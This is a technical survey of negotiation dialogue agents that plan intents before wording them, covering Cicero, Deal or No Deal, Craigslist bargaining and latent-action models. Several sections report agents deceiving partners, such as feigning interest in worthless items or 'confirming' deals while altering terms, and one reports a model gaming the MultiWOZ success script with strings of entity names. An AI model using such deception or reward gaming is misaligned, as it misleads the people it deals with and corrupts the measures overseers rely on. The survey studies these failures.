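# Dialogue agents that speak from planned intents

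## Background: imitation, planning and intents in dialogue

A dialogue agent that speaks from planned intents is a program that combines a planner with a language model. The planner decides what the next message should achieve and passes the language model an intent, which is a representation of that purpose. The language model, a program that assigns probabilities to possible next words given the words before them, then writes the message. Researchers have tried this design mostly in negotiation, where they can score the result.

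The best-known example is Cicero, which a team at Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues took a single position with Cicero playing England and changed only the planned moves. In one plan, England ships an army from Edinburgh to Belgium with French help, and Cicero asked France for support: "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?" In another, England sends that army to Norway and helps France take Belgium, and Cicero offered France support instead: "Let me know if you want me to support you to Bel". When two plans both put the English army in Norway, Cicero sent Russia the same message, asking whether Russia would mind.

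### The rules of Diplomacy

Seven players each control a European power (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey) on a map of 75 regions. Thirty-four of the regions are supply centres, and a player who holds 18 of them wins outright. Each winter, players with more supply centres than units (armies and fleets) may build new units, and players with fewer must disband the excess.

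Each spring and fall, players first negotiate privately in pairs. They may discuss anything, and their promises are not binding. All players then submit their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its region, move to a neighbouring one, or support another unit's hold or move. A fleet at sea can also convoy an army across the water. There are no dice and all units are equally strong, so a lone attacker normally fails against a lone defender. With support from a second unit, the attacker can dislodge the defender, and the supporting unit may belong to another player.

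Most of the talk in the game is about this support from other players. A player can rarely make progress alone, and because orders are simultaneous, a player who relies on another's support learns only afterwards whether the other player gave it or attacked instead.

Most games end without an outright winner. In Cicero's games, play stopped at the end of the game year 1908, and each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of the number of centres they held, so ten centres earned four times as much as five. There is also a "no-press" variant, with the same board and orders but no conversation, which researchers used for years before they attempted the full game.

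### What imitation can and cannot teach

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce what humans said or did in recorded data. For dialogue, each training example pairs a context (the conversation so far and, in a game, the state of the board) with the message a human sent next. Training adjusts the model to give that message a higher probability, word by word. When the data are actions, researchers often call the same procedure behavioural cloning.

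The usual measure of an imitation model is perplexity, which reflects how well the model predicts words that humans wrote. Lower is better. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), an early project on bargaining, reported a perplexity of 5.47 for its imitation model. This means that the model's uncertainty about the next word was, on average, equivalent to a choice among five or six equally likely words. Because perplexity tracks resemblance to human writing, a message can score very well on it and still be a terrible thing to send.

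That bargaining model, for example, wrote fluently but negotiated badly because it compromised too readily. Lewis and colleagues attribute such behaviour to probability. There are far fewer ways to accept an offer than to make a counter-offer, so an acceptance will often be more likely than any one counter-offer, even when holding out would lead to a better deal.

The general limit has a short proof, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, set out. Suppose *k* people produce the data, each equally often in every situation, and person *i* gives answer *y* in situation *x* with probability *f*ᵢ(*y* | *x*). A perfect imitator with unlimited data learns the average of these distributions:

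f̄(*y* | *x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*y* | *x*)

Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so the imitator's expected reward is the average of the individual rewards and can never exceed the highest of them. If three people score 4, 5 and 9 points, their imitator scores 6 on average.

A model trained by imitation can sometimes surpass its teachers, despite the common claim that it cannot. People who run language models usually lower a setting called the temperature, which concentrates probability on the most likely outputs. Zhang and colleagues proved that this amounts to a majority vote among the sources. They then trained a chess model only on games by players rated up to 1000, and at a temperature near zero it played at a rating of about 1500.

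But the vote cancels only mistakes that differ from person to person. The same team's model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the team attributes to less diverse data. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built artificial experts who each knew a fifth of a set of facts and erred independently on the rest. A model trained on 100 of them answered over 80% of questions correctly. They caution that real non-experts tend to share misconceptions, which a vote does not cancel. A model can still improve on its sources if people write mostly about what they know, or if it can combine facts that no single source held together. None of this helps much in bargaining, where the most likely reply may be to agree too soon, and lowering the temperature would tend to make that reply more common.

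A model that learns to imitate people's messages also copies their dishonesty. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues had Diplomacy players label each message as truthful or deceptive as they sent it. Of the 17,289 messages they collected in 2020, close to five percent were lies. The players could earn a small bonus for successful lies, so the rate in ordinary games may differ somewhat. A model that imitated these messages perfectly would lie about as often as the players did, and in similar situations. But a player who promises support and then attacks usually makes the promise as part of a plan, whereas nothing in the training of a model that learns only from messages connects the promise to a move.

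One simple remedy is to imitate better players. Bakhtin and colleagues labelled each training message with the sender's rating, from 1 to 5, and set the label to 5 whenever Cicero played. Cicero then imitated roughly the top fifth of players instead of the average player. This was still imitation, and the team wanted an agent that could write better messages than those in its data.

### Learning from reward

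In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent acts, receives a number called the reward that measures its success, and becomes more likely to make choices that brought more reward. Training produces a policy, a probability distribution over actions in each situation. Imitation also produces a policy, but the training signal is human behaviour instead of reward.

Rewards in a negotiation usually come at the end, which makes it hard to judge a single message or move. Two standard aids are value functions and rollouts. A value function is a learned estimate of the score a player can expect from a given position, so the agent can judge a move without playing the game out. In a rollout, the program simulates the rest of the dialogue or game from each candidate choice, usually several times, and compares the average scores.

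The agent also needs someone to practise against. In self-play it plays against copies of itself, which is easy to arrange and, in some games, sufficient. For finite two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, certain self-play methods converge on a policy that no opponent can beat on average. This guarantee does not extend to Diplomacy, where copies of one agent can settle on conventions that suit each other but confuse other players. Bakhtin and colleagues had found that, even without conversation, a self-play method that reached superhuman strength in two-player versions of Diplomacy did poorly in games with several humans because its policy did not fit what human allies expected.

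The problem is worse for language because the meaning of words is entirely a matter of convention. Training an agent's wording directly on reward can make its text lose its normal human meaning or fluency, an effect known as language drift.

*Strategic Dialogue Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cuayáhuitl and Keizer, 2015) gave early evidence that agents learn to bargain better from reward than from imitation. It compared two trading policies for Settlers of Catan, a board game in which players collect and trade resources. One policy was trained by reinforcement learning (RL) and the other on human trading dialogues. Against the same three computer players, the RL policy won 53% of games and the imitation policy won 27%.

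Keizer, Guhe and colleagues (2017) then tested agents against people in *Evaluating Persuasion Strategies and Deep Reinforcement Learning methods for Negotiation Dialogue agents*. Each person played against three copies of one agent, so a human as skilled as the agent would win 25% of games on average. Humans won two of eleven games (18.2%) against the RL negotiator and four of nine (44.4%) against the one trained on human data. The direction of this difference agrees with the simulations, but there were too few games to tell how large the gap is with human players.

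The Catan agents avoided language drift because training on reward never changed their wording. The RL negotiator chose among 73 actions: 70 possible trade offers, plus accept, reject and counter-offer.

### Splitting the probability of a message

How can an agent keep unrestricted human language and still choose its aims by reward? Write *c* for the context, *m* for the message and *z* for the intent. Elementary probability gives

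P(*m* | *c*) = Σ_z P(*m* | *c*, *z*) P(*z* | *c*)

P(*z* | *c*) is how often people in this context have each intent, and P(*m* | *c*, *z*) is how people with that intent put it into words. Summing their product over all intents gives back the ordinary imitation model.

Take the English position again, with invented numbers. Suppose that 70% of human players in England's place want Belgium for themselves and 30% would rather give it to France. A pure imitator asks for French support about 70% of the time and offers its own support about 30% of the time, whichever happens to be the better move. Now let a planner examine the position and settle on one intent, *z**. Put that choice in place of P(*z* | *c*), and the sum collapses to

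P(*m* | *c*, *z**)

Control by intents relies on this substitution. The language model still imitates the human messages it was trained on, but it controls only the wording. The planner can use search, RL or hand-written rules, and its designers can improve it without retraining the language model.

Yarats and Lewis (2018), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, wrote the sum in this form and described the aim as separating "what to say" from "how to say it". Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, used a stricter version, P(*m* | *z*) P(*z* | *c*), in which the text generator receives information about the context only through the intent.

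The equation holds for any *z*, even a useless one. If the language model has learned to ignore *z*, then P(*m* | *c*, *z*) equals P(*m* | *c*) and the planner's choice has no effect on the text. Yarats and Lewis guarded against this by withholding the agent's goals from the text generator, so it could get information about them only from *z* and the earlier messages.

A planner can also pick an intent unlike anything in the training data, which leaves the model with few human messages to imitate. Bakhtin and colleagues ran into this problem when Cicero planned an attack, because people rarely tell the victim honestly that they are about to attack.

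Researchers have given *z* several forms. In Cicero it is a set of planned moves for the speaker and the recipient. In other agents it is a dialogue act, which is a short symbolic description such as propose(price=15), or a latent intent, which is an unlabelled code that the system learns from data. In all these agents, "intent" refers to the intent behind the agent's own next message, whereas designers of customer-service systems use the word for what the user wants. *Generating Dialogue Agents via Automated Planning* (Botea, Muise and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of classifying a remark about the weather in Paris as ASKED-ABOUT-WEATHER.

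### Older systems with the same division

Dialogue systems separated deciding what to say from wording it long before neural language models. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces one tradition to GUS, a 1977 travel-planning program. Such a system works from a frame, a form with slots for details like destination and date. In later spoken systems, a speech recogniser and a language-understanding module turned the caller's words into symbols, and a dialogue manager chose the next act, such as asking for the destination. A separate generator turned that act into a sentence.

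Researchers later trained dialogue managers with RL. The learning problem stayed manageable because the manager picked from a short list of acts, but the list was also a weakness. Zhao and colleagues point out that the method suits only simple domains, where designers can write down every act in advance.

Keizer and colleagues give an example from the annotated Catan chats in which "can i get an ore?" is labelled as an offer, addressed to all players, to receive one ore. These labels contain everything a trading policy needs, but they can't represent threats or appeals to an old alliance, which make up much of the conversation in Diplomacy.

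The method for steering free text came from a different line of work. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter language model on 140 gigabytes of text, with a short label called a control code in front of each training sequence. They took most of the codes from information that already came with the text, such as its source website or forum, so nobody had to label it by hand. Users of the trained model can then choose a code to steer the text it generates. Given the opening "My neighbor is", the model continued with a complaint about a jerk next door when the code was Relationships, and with a neighbour threatening to sue over the use of a swimming pool when it was Legal.

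In the notation above, a control code is a *z* that a person picks. Bakhtin and colleagues cite CTRL as the source of the technique and use planned moves as Cicero's codes. Website labels come with the text, but human Diplomacy messages have no record of the plan behind them, so the team had to infer a plan for every message before training.

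## Bargaining agents: training the words or training the intents

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers trained bargaining agents in three ways: imitation alone, imitation followed by RL on all of the language model's parameters, and imitation followed by RL on only the part that chooses the intent. Much of the evidence comes from one small task, which Lewis and colleagues at Facebook designed for their paper *Deal or No Deal?*.

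### Dividing books, hats and balls

Two players see the same collection of five to seven books, hats and balls and have to agree on who gets what. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points for the whole collection. After chatting, each separately enters the deal they believe they made. Both score zero if the entries conflict or if they give up, which they may do after ten turns.

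Suppose two players must divide one book, one hat and four balls. Player A values the book at 9, the hat at 1 and the balls at nothing. Player B values the book at nothing, the hat at 6 and each ball at 1. There are 20 ways to divide the items, but A should get the book and B the balls, which leaves only the hat to bargain over. If B gets the hat, A scores 9 and B scores 10. If A gets it, A scores 10 and B scores 4. Neither player can see this at the start, because neither knows the other's values.

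Yarats and Lewis printed a dialogue in which two of their agents bargained over these same items. A first asked for the book and the hat, and B wanted the hat and two balls. A replied that the balls were worthless, B insisted on the hat "or no deal", and A answered, "Then no deal." B asked about the balls, A offered the hat in exchange for the book, and they settled on 9 points for A and 10 for B. A had risked losing those 9 points by holding out for several turns over one point.

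Lewis and colleagues paid workers to hold 5,808 such dialogues. The workers reached a deal 80% of the time and averaged 6.0 points. In nearly a quarter of their deals, one player could have scored more without the other scoring less. The imitation model that compromised too readily was a recurrent neural network that the team trained on these dialogues to predict each next word from the items, the player's values and the conversation so far.

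### Reward for every word

To improve on it, the team let one copy of the imitation model practise against another copy whose parameters stayed fixed. At the end of each dialogue the learning agent received its score *r*, and training gave the word at position *t* the credit

R_t = γ^(T−t) (r − μ)

Here μ is the running average of earlier scores, *T* is the length of the dialogue, and γ is 0.95, so later words get more credit than earlier ones. The update makes a word more likely in its context if its credit is positive and less likely if it is negative. After a good deal, every word the agent wrote becomes more likely, including the odd ones. The same parameters control grammar and strategy, and the update doesn't distinguish a shrewd demand from a strange way of phrasing it.

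The team also tried rollouts, which do not change the agent's parameters. Before each turn, the agent drafted 10 candidate messages, simulated five continuations of each, and sent the message with the highest average score. The table shows each agent's average score, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

| Agent | Score against the imitation model | Score against people | Deals reached with people |
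|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| RL on all parameters | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with rollouts | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| RL with rollouts | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

The RL agent scored lower against people than the imitation model it started from, although RL looked like a large success in simulation. Lewis and colleagues concluded that reasoning about goals beats imitation with humans too. For RL without rollouts, this holds only if one ignores failed negotiations, and even then the gain is small (6.4 points per deal against 6.2). Agents that used RL or rollouts tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. The imitation model eventually gave in, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

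Some of the tactics were also deceptive. In one dialogue, the agent with RL and rollouts valued two hats at 5 points each and everything else at nothing. It first demanded everything except the ball, then offered four worthless books as a concession and took the hats for the full 10 points. Nobody had programmed this, and the workers whose messages formed the training data were generally honest.

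### Language drift

The team kept the practice partner fixed because, when it updated both agents, their messages diverged from human language. Facebook's account of the project describes the agents as having developed their own language for negotiating. In the summer of 2017, news stories claimed that the company had shut the program down for getting too smart. WTOP's *No, Facebook did not shut down AI program for getting too smart* (2017) reproduced some of the exchange, in which one bot wrote "i can i i everything else" and the other replied with "Balls have zero to me" and a long string of further "to me"s. The fact-checking site Snopes reprinted an explanation from Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, who said, "There was no reward to sticking to English language."

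Besides keeping the partner fixed, the team made one imitation update after every four RL updates. With both safeguards, perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, so the published agents still wrote recognisable English.

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem as a general hazard of training dialogue agents on human text and then fine-tuning them in a simulator to complete a task.

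*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measured how much a model's English deteriorates under RL. It chained two translation models, one from French to English and the other from English to German, and trained the first by RL to write whatever English helped the second produce the right German. The models communicated better even as the text between them became less like English. BLEU, a score for overlap with a human translation, rose from 16.30 to 24.51 for the German and fell from 27.18 to 12.38 for the English.

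Adding a reward for fluent English brought the English score back to between 21.63 and 25.05, depending on the text used to train the fluency model. But Lee and colleagues point out that fluent sentences can still lose their usual meaning, since a pair of agents could in principle use "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. A further reward for matching a picture of the scene helped in every version they tried.

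In their most relevant control experiment, they froze the French-to-English model, so the English could not drift, and trained only the German side. The German score still reached 22.37, so about three quarters of the improvement required no change to the English wording. In 2017, leaving the wording alone looked safer, but all these networks were tiny by present standards, and RL on whole utterances has since become a normal way to train large language models.

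### Codes for what a message does

Wen, Miao and colleagues (2017), in *Latent Intention Dialogue Models*, had already tried this in a system that helped people find restaurants in Cambridge. Their model chose one of 50 to 100 latent intents and wrote a reply from it. RL updated only the small network that chose the intent. To keep the text generator from learning to write replies without using the intent, they automatically grouped replies by their content words and used the groups as intent labels for 35% to 43% of the data.

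Grouping sentences by their words works better for restaurant information than for bargaining. Changing "one" to "two" barely alters a sentence but makes it a different offer, and two sentences with almost no words in common can propose the same deal. Yarats and Lewis therefore built codes that depend on a message's effect.

They first trained a classifier to predict the final deal from a dialogue. Given an unfinished dialogue, it estimates which deal the players would enter if they stopped there.

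Next came the codes, 50 for each possible set of items. An encoder reads a message and assigns it a code, and a second network, which sees the items and the codes but none of the words, has to predict the *next* message and the classifier's current estimate of the deal. During training the program tries all 50 codes for each message and keeps

z* = argmax_z log [ P(next message, deal | *z*, earlier codes) · P(*z* | message) ]

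It then adjusts the networks to make that choice more likely. The second network never has to reproduce the message, so training does not favor recording the message's wording in the code. In a negotiation over two books, one hat and two balls, the same code produced two messages that proposed the same split. One was "i would like the hat and 1 book", and the other refused to give up the hat but offered the other side a book and both balls.

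The third step was to train the generator, which turns a code and the previous messages into a new message without access to the agent's values.

The best code for a message depends on what happens afterwards, and that information isn't available to an agent about to speak. So a further network, the intent policy, learned to predict codes from the items, the agent's own values and the conversation so far. At this stage the whole system was still trained only to imitate.

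RL then changed only the intent policy. Reaching a good deal made the chosen codes more likely in similar situations, but did not change how the generator expressed each code.

The codes also improved rollouts. Several of 10 messages sampled from an ordinary language model may paraphrase the same offer, and simulating all of them wastes computation. Yarats and Lewis instead took the most probable distinct codes, generated one message from each and ran the simulations from those messages.

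### Large gains in simulation, small ones with people

Even without RL or rollouts, the coded model, which had only learned to imitate people, averaged 6.75 points against a word-level model similar to the one in *Deal or No Deal?*, while a copy of that word-level model averaged 5.33. The gain depended on how the codes were learned. A variant without the pre-training on later messages and deals, which Yarats and Lewis describe as close to the system of Wen and colleagues, scored 4.68, lower than the word-level model that used no intents.

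Rollouts raised scores further. Against the coded model without rollouts, the same model scored 7.81 with ordinary rollouts and 8.41 with rollouts over distinct codes. In the RL comparison, training all parameters produced high scores but poor language, while training only the intent policy raised scores and kept perplexity close to its starting level.

The researchers then ran 1,415 dialogues in which people bargained with one of six agents or with another person, and afterwards rated their partner's language from 1 to 5.

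| Agent | Score, word-level | Score, coded | Language, word-level | Language, coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.30 | 5.42 | 3.56 | 3.68 |
| With RL | 6.01 | 6.26 | 3.52 | 3.60 |
| With rollouts | 6.99 | 7.45 | 3.43 | 3.55 |

Human partners scored 6.64 and received a language rating of 3.85. The coded agent did better in all six comparisons, but by small margins. Its lead fell from 1.42 points in simulation to 0.12 with people, and the ratings differ by about a tenth of a point. Yarats and Lewis gave no confidence intervals for these figures. If scores vary by about three points between dialogues, a difference of 0.6 could easily arise by chance with roughly 200 dialogues per partner, and all three differences in score with people are smaller than that.

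The ratings also complicate the argument about drift, because they provide little evidence that people in these dialogues noticed any in the word-level agent. RL lowered that agent's language-quality rating by 0.04 of a point and the coded agent's by 0.08. The coded agent was already rated higher before RL began.

Training only the intent policy had a clearer benefit for repetition. After RL with interleaved imitation updates on all parameters, the agent repeated a message in 12% of dialogues, compared with 1% after RL on the intent policy alone. The coded model also relied less on stock replies such as "deal" or "ok", sending 245 in 1,000 dialogues, compared with 815 for a model without codes that had almost the same perplexity. Its greater variety came with more contradictions within a message, 23 compared with the other model's 11.

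One kind of misleading message survived the change, in which an agent appeared to confirm an agreement while altering its terms. A typical example is "Okay deal, so I get 3 hats" after an offer that gave the other side two hats. Such messages are good English, but real people would find them infuriating. Yarats and Lewis saw them only in models that used rollouts. Lewis and colleagues had noticed a related habit of opening with "Deal" and then making a counter-offer. They suggested that because such openings in the human data usually come near the end of a conversation and rarely meet with further bargaining, the simulated partner tends to accept whatever follows. A planner that searches for messages the simulated partner will accept can exploit this weakness whether or not the generator is frozen.

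### Dialogue acts for haggling over a price

A learned code is an unlabeled number, so a developer who wants the agent to split the difference has no obvious way to specify that. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) used readable dialogue acts instead. They also wanted richer conversation than demands for items such as hats, so they collected 6,682 dialogues in which paid workers played buyers and sellers of real items from the classified-advertisement site Craigslist. Both sides saw the listing price, and the buyer also had a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of it.

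Their system has three parts. A parser applies simple rules to each incoming message. The first mention of a price becomes propose, a new price becomes counter, and a message that starts with a question word becomes inquire. For example, "How about 150?" becomes propose(price=150). A manager then reads the sequence of acts so far and picks the next one, such as counter(price=245).

Finally, a generator searches the human dialogues for messages that performed the chosen act in reply to the same kind of act. It ranks them by how closely their original context resembles the present conversation, samples one from the top of the list and fills in the new price. It needs the full conversation because the acts omit so much of each message's content. For example, one seller in the data offered a television for $245 and promised free delivery to a buyer who lived nearby, but the act for that message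 contains only the price.

The team used RL to train only the manager. They tried three rewards (a good price, a fair price and a long conversation) and compared managers that chose acts with models that chose words. They also built a hybrid, in which a learned model picked the type of act and hand-written rules set the price, usually by splitting the difference. The table shows results with people on the Craigslist task for imitation and for RL with the good-price reward. Utility is 1 when the agent gets its own target price and 0 at the midpoint between the two sides' targets.

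| Agent | Human-likeness (1–5) | Deals reached | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, words | 3.0 | 75% | −0.32 |
| Imitation, acts | 3.3 | 84% | 0.06 |
| Imitation, acts with price rules | 3.6 | 75% | 0.23 |
| RL, words | 1.7 | 31% | 1.00 |
| RL, acts | 2.8 | 22% | 1.00 |
| People | 4.3 | 91% | −0.07 |

The agent trained with word-level RL collapsed into repetition, with three sentences making up 81.6% of what it wrote. The versions trained for fairness or length used three sentences for all their messages. Training with acts prevented this collapse, but the comparison somewhat favors the act-based agents. To keep the conditions equal, the team left out the interleaved imitation updates that had protected the agents in *Deal or No Deal?*. The act-based agents also copied their sentences from people, which makes broken grammar unlikely under any reward.

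Using acts did not make the agent a better negotiator in the ordinary sense. Its utility of 1.00 after RL means that it got its full price whenever it reached a deal, but it reached one only 22% of the time. On the item-division task, RL for utility cut the act-based agent's average score with people from 5.2 to 3.3. The agent had learned to name a price and refuse to change it, because its simulated partner gave in after a few refusals. Lewis and colleagues had reported the same failure a year earlier, and moving RL from words to acts did not fix it.

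The hand-written rules produced the most human-like agent on both tasks, and it reached a respectable share of deals. A developer could add a rule such as "make a small concession" because the acts were named and included prices.

Readable acts also made it easier to see how each reward had changed behavior. The models all drew their sentences from the same stock of human messages, but a buyer trained with RL to hold long conversations asked questions in 42.4% of its messages, compared with 30.2% for the other models, and tended to wait for the other side to submit an offer.

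### Latent actions in larger numbers

Fifty codes may be enough for dividing a few items, but most conversations need more. Zhao and colleagues gave each reply a code with 10 positions, each of which could take 20 values, which allowed 20¹⁰ (about ten trillion) codes. As in the earlier systems, RL changed only the choice of code. An agent that treats each word as an action may make hundreds of choices in a dialogue before it learns the score. An agent that chooses codes makes one choice per turn, so working out which choices affected the score is much easier.

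On the item-division task, word-level RL and latent-action RL earned similar rewards from a simulated partner (7.61 and 7.27). Perplexity rose from 5.23 to 8.23 with word-level RL, but only from 5.35 to 6.14 with latent-action RL. Across 200 test scenarios, the word-level agent went from 109 distinct replies to five. It had learned that the simulated partner would eventually agree if it kept insisting on the hat and the ball. The latent-action agent went from 58 distinct replies to 202 and learned to ask about preferences and vary its offers.

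The contrast was even sharper on MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,438 conversations about services such as trains and restaurants. An automatic script checked whether the system had supplied everything the user asked for. Both methods raised the success rate to about 79%, close to the human operators' 82.3%. But the word-level model did it by emitting strings of train numbers, places and days that satisfied the script. Its BLEU score fell from 18.9 to 1.4, while the latent-action model's fell from 19.1 to 12.8.

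A model with a frozen generator can still score worse on perplexity and BLEU because both compare its replies with what a human said at that point. An agent that has learned to make different offers, or to volunteer more information, will score worse on both even if its English is perfect. The small rise in perplexity could therefore have occurred without any drift in wording, but Zhao and colleagues tested only against simulators and recorded dialogues, so they had no human judgments of the wording.

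The standard method trains the generator on codes inferred from the correct reply, but in use the generator receives codes from a policy that has no access to the reply. Models with this mismatch had perplexities of 80 or more on the bargaining data, and training the generator on the policy's own codes reduced perplexity to about 5. When the team replaced the discrete codes with continuous vectors, RL was unstable, probably because it moved into regions where the generator had not been trained. Discrete codes limit the planner to combinations of parts that appeared in training.

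With the generator frozen, language can still drift in one way, when the listener takes a message to mean something that a human would not. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) call this pragmatic drift in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, which studies a game where a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener must identify it. They distinguish it from structural drift, where grammar decays, and semantic drift, where words no longer fit what they describe.

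One experiment isolated pragmatic drift by letting the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. When RL trained only the speaker's choice of caption, while the listener also learned, human listeners were slightly more accurate than the artificial one (92% against 88%). When RL also adjusted how both agents processed the pictures, the artificial listener's accuracy rose to 96% and that of human listeners fell to 88%. In one case the speaker said "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, so a person could only guess. The artificial listener chose correctly because the phrase had acquired a private meaning between the two agents.

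The bargaining agents were less exposed to this because they practised against partners that did not learn. If both sides had trained their intent policies together, they could have developed similar conventions about what each offer signals, and a grammar check would not have revealed them.

### Readable acts or learned codes

Dialogue acts are easy to inspect and to override, but somebody has to define them. The parser in the Craigslist system had fewer than ten types of act and needed separate rules for prices and for books and hats. Anything outside its list, such as the offer of free delivery, is invisible to the manager and can't become part of its strategy. (Cicero's designers could avoid this work to some extent, because Diplomacy comes with a precise notation for moves.)

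Learned codes require no labels and can capture distinctions that nobody thought to write down. But to find out what a code means, a developer has to sample messages from it and look for a pattern. He et al. objected that such codes let people discover dialogue acts after the fact but give them no control over strategy. The codes may also not transfer from one collection of items to another, since Yarats and Lewis learned a separate set for each.

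Huang, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizable and Explainable Dialogue Generation via Explicit Action Learning*, tried to get the benefits of both. Their system learns to summarise each reply in a few words from a fixed vocabulary, such as "request, departure", and uses the summary as the intent. It needs no labels for the acts, but it needs a record of what the user has asked for so far, which it uses to identify the words that matter.

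On MultiWOZ, this system completed 77.1% of tasks when trained on all the data, and the best competing system with learned codes completed 76.2%. With a fifth of the data, the figures were 61.8% and 56.2%. Readable intents therefore didn't reduce performance here, and they helped when examples were scarce, presumably because a word like "departure" means much the same in conversations about taxis and trains.

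They also let developers see which part of the system went wrong. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a user asks for a train from Kings Lynn and the system asks where the user would like to depart from. The planner was at fault, because the chosen intent already contained "request" and "departure". In another, the intent was to give information about a restaurant's food and area, but the generator mistakenly produced a reply asking whether the user had a preferred area. The summaries are not always right, though. The system labelled one reply as information about a restaurant's area when it gave the street address, which would have misled a developer who trusted the label.

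## Teaching a language model to speak from planned moves

To train Cicero's language model to write from planned moves, the Meta team first had to automatically reconstruct the plan behind each message in its records of human games. The trained model still wrote some faulty messages, so the team built a series of checks to catch them.

Meta AI's project announcement, *CICERO* (2022), describes how the agent produces a message. Cicero predicts what every player will do, refines the predictions by planning, and chooses an intent for itself and its conversation partner. The language model then drafts several messages from that intent, and filters remove the bad ones.

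### What the language model reads

The team started with R2C2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters already trained on internet text. They trained it further on 40,408 games from webDiplomacy.net, which contained 12,901,662 messages.

*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) lists everything the model receives before it predicts a message. It gets the sender's conversations with all six other players, the current position, the orders from recent turns, any votes for a draw, the game settings, the sender's rating and the number of seconds since the last message. It also gets the intent, which consists of planned orders for the sender and the recipient from the current turn through the next turn in which units move. The model receives all of this as text, cut off at 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words).

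In one sample input, Turkey is about to write to Austria in the fall of 1902. In the intent, a Turkish fleet moves from the Aegean Sea to the Ionian Sea, and an Austrian fleet in Greece supports the move. The model should learn to produce a message that begins "i want you to support me into the ION" and adds that Turkey can't have Italy in the Aegean. The request follows directly from the planned orders, but the model has to infer the reason from the board, where two Italian fleets are close by.

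Because the planner supplies only legal orders, the language model doesn't have to learn which moves are legal or good. It still has to write like a sensible player, and the human messages varied widely in style and quality. The problem was worst at the start of a game, when there was no conversation to continue. The team had expert players write model openings and added two of these to the message history as if Cicero had already sent them to other players. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs, participants preferred the message written with these examples 73% of the time.

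A separate model decides whether Cicero should write to a given player. It imitates when people write and has no access to the intent, so Cicero could plan a joint attack and fail to mention it to the partner. The human data was also a poor guide because players were silent too often. The top 5% of players by rating sent almost two and a half times as many messages per turn as the average player. To make up for this, the team had Cicero try to write to everyone on each turn of the first two game years, and after that to any player with whom its plan involves support, a convoy or a shared target.

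### Inferring a plan for every message

Bakhtin and colleagues define a message's intent as the actions that the sender and recipient will most likely take, now and over the next few turns, if no further dialogue follows. Like the codes that Yarats and Lewis learned for bargaining, intents represent a message's effect rather than its wording, so a polite request and a blunt demand for the same support have the same intent.

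The orders that the two players submit at the end of the turn are poor labels for the training messages, because people lie and change their minds. For example, England might promise to support a French army into Holland and then attack France instead. If the promise were labelled with the attack, the language model would learn to write friendly promises whenever the planner gave it an attack, and the team would have accidentally trained Cicero to deceive people.

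Changes of mind cause a different problem. If two players agree on one plan and replace it ten minutes later, their final orders don't match their earlier messages. A model trained on many such pairs of messages and orders learns to ignore the intent because it poorly predicts the text.

The team trained a second model, the intent model, to predict the orders that would follow from a conversation, and used its predictions as labels. They started with a smaller language model already trained to predict Diplomacy messages, then trained it to predict orders from the same games. They removed the turns in which a player had probably lied so that the model wouldn't learn that promises often precede betrayals.

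Nobody had marked the lies in 40,000 games, so the team looked for turns after which an accusation seemed likely. They wrote a set of messages such as "you lied to me last turn" and used a dialogue model to estimate how probable each one would be at the start of the next turn, given what the players had said and then done. The lie score of a turn is

L = max_{i,j} Σ_m P(player *i* sends accusation *m* to player *j* | this turn's messages, the next position)

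The sum runs over all the accusations, and the maximum picks out the pair of players most likely to have an accusation between them. The team dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores. This cut-off does not estimate how often people lied. The method would also tend to miss a lie that the victim could not discover from the board.

The intent model labelled each message using only the conversation up to that message. To predict the sender's orders, it used all of the sender's conversations. To predict the recipient's orders, it used only the conversation between the two of them, as though the recipient were coordinating with nobody else.

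The team then added two invented messages to the end of the conversation, one from each player, both reading "I've entered those orders." People write messages like these in human games when they have agreed on something, so adding them made the prediction follow the latest proposal.

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the result with a short exchange in which England asks whether France would like the fleet in the North Sea to support Belgium. In the label for this message, the fleet supports a French army that stays in Belgium. France answers that the army is moving to Holland, and England replies, "Alright i'll support you in". In the label for this reply, the fleet supports the move to Holland. England sent both messages in the same turn, so its final orders could have matched at most one of them.

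These labels depart a little from the formal definition. If a player proposes something that the recipient would almost certainly refuse, the most likely outcome is a refusal, but the invented messages push the label towards acceptance. A liar's promise is likewise labelled with the promised moves, whatever the liar planned to do. Both departures help, because the language model needs to learn which words go with which moves. "Intent" in Cicero's training data therefore refers to what a message proposes, rather than the human sender's private purpose.

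To test the labels, members of the team marked 194 messages by hand with the orders each one mentioned. The simplest version of the intent model included those orders in its prediction for 77% of the messages. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue raised this to 87%, adding the invented agreements raised it to 93%, and removing the probable lies raised it to 97%. The last gain amounts to about eight messages, so the lie score, though ingenious, may not have mattered much.

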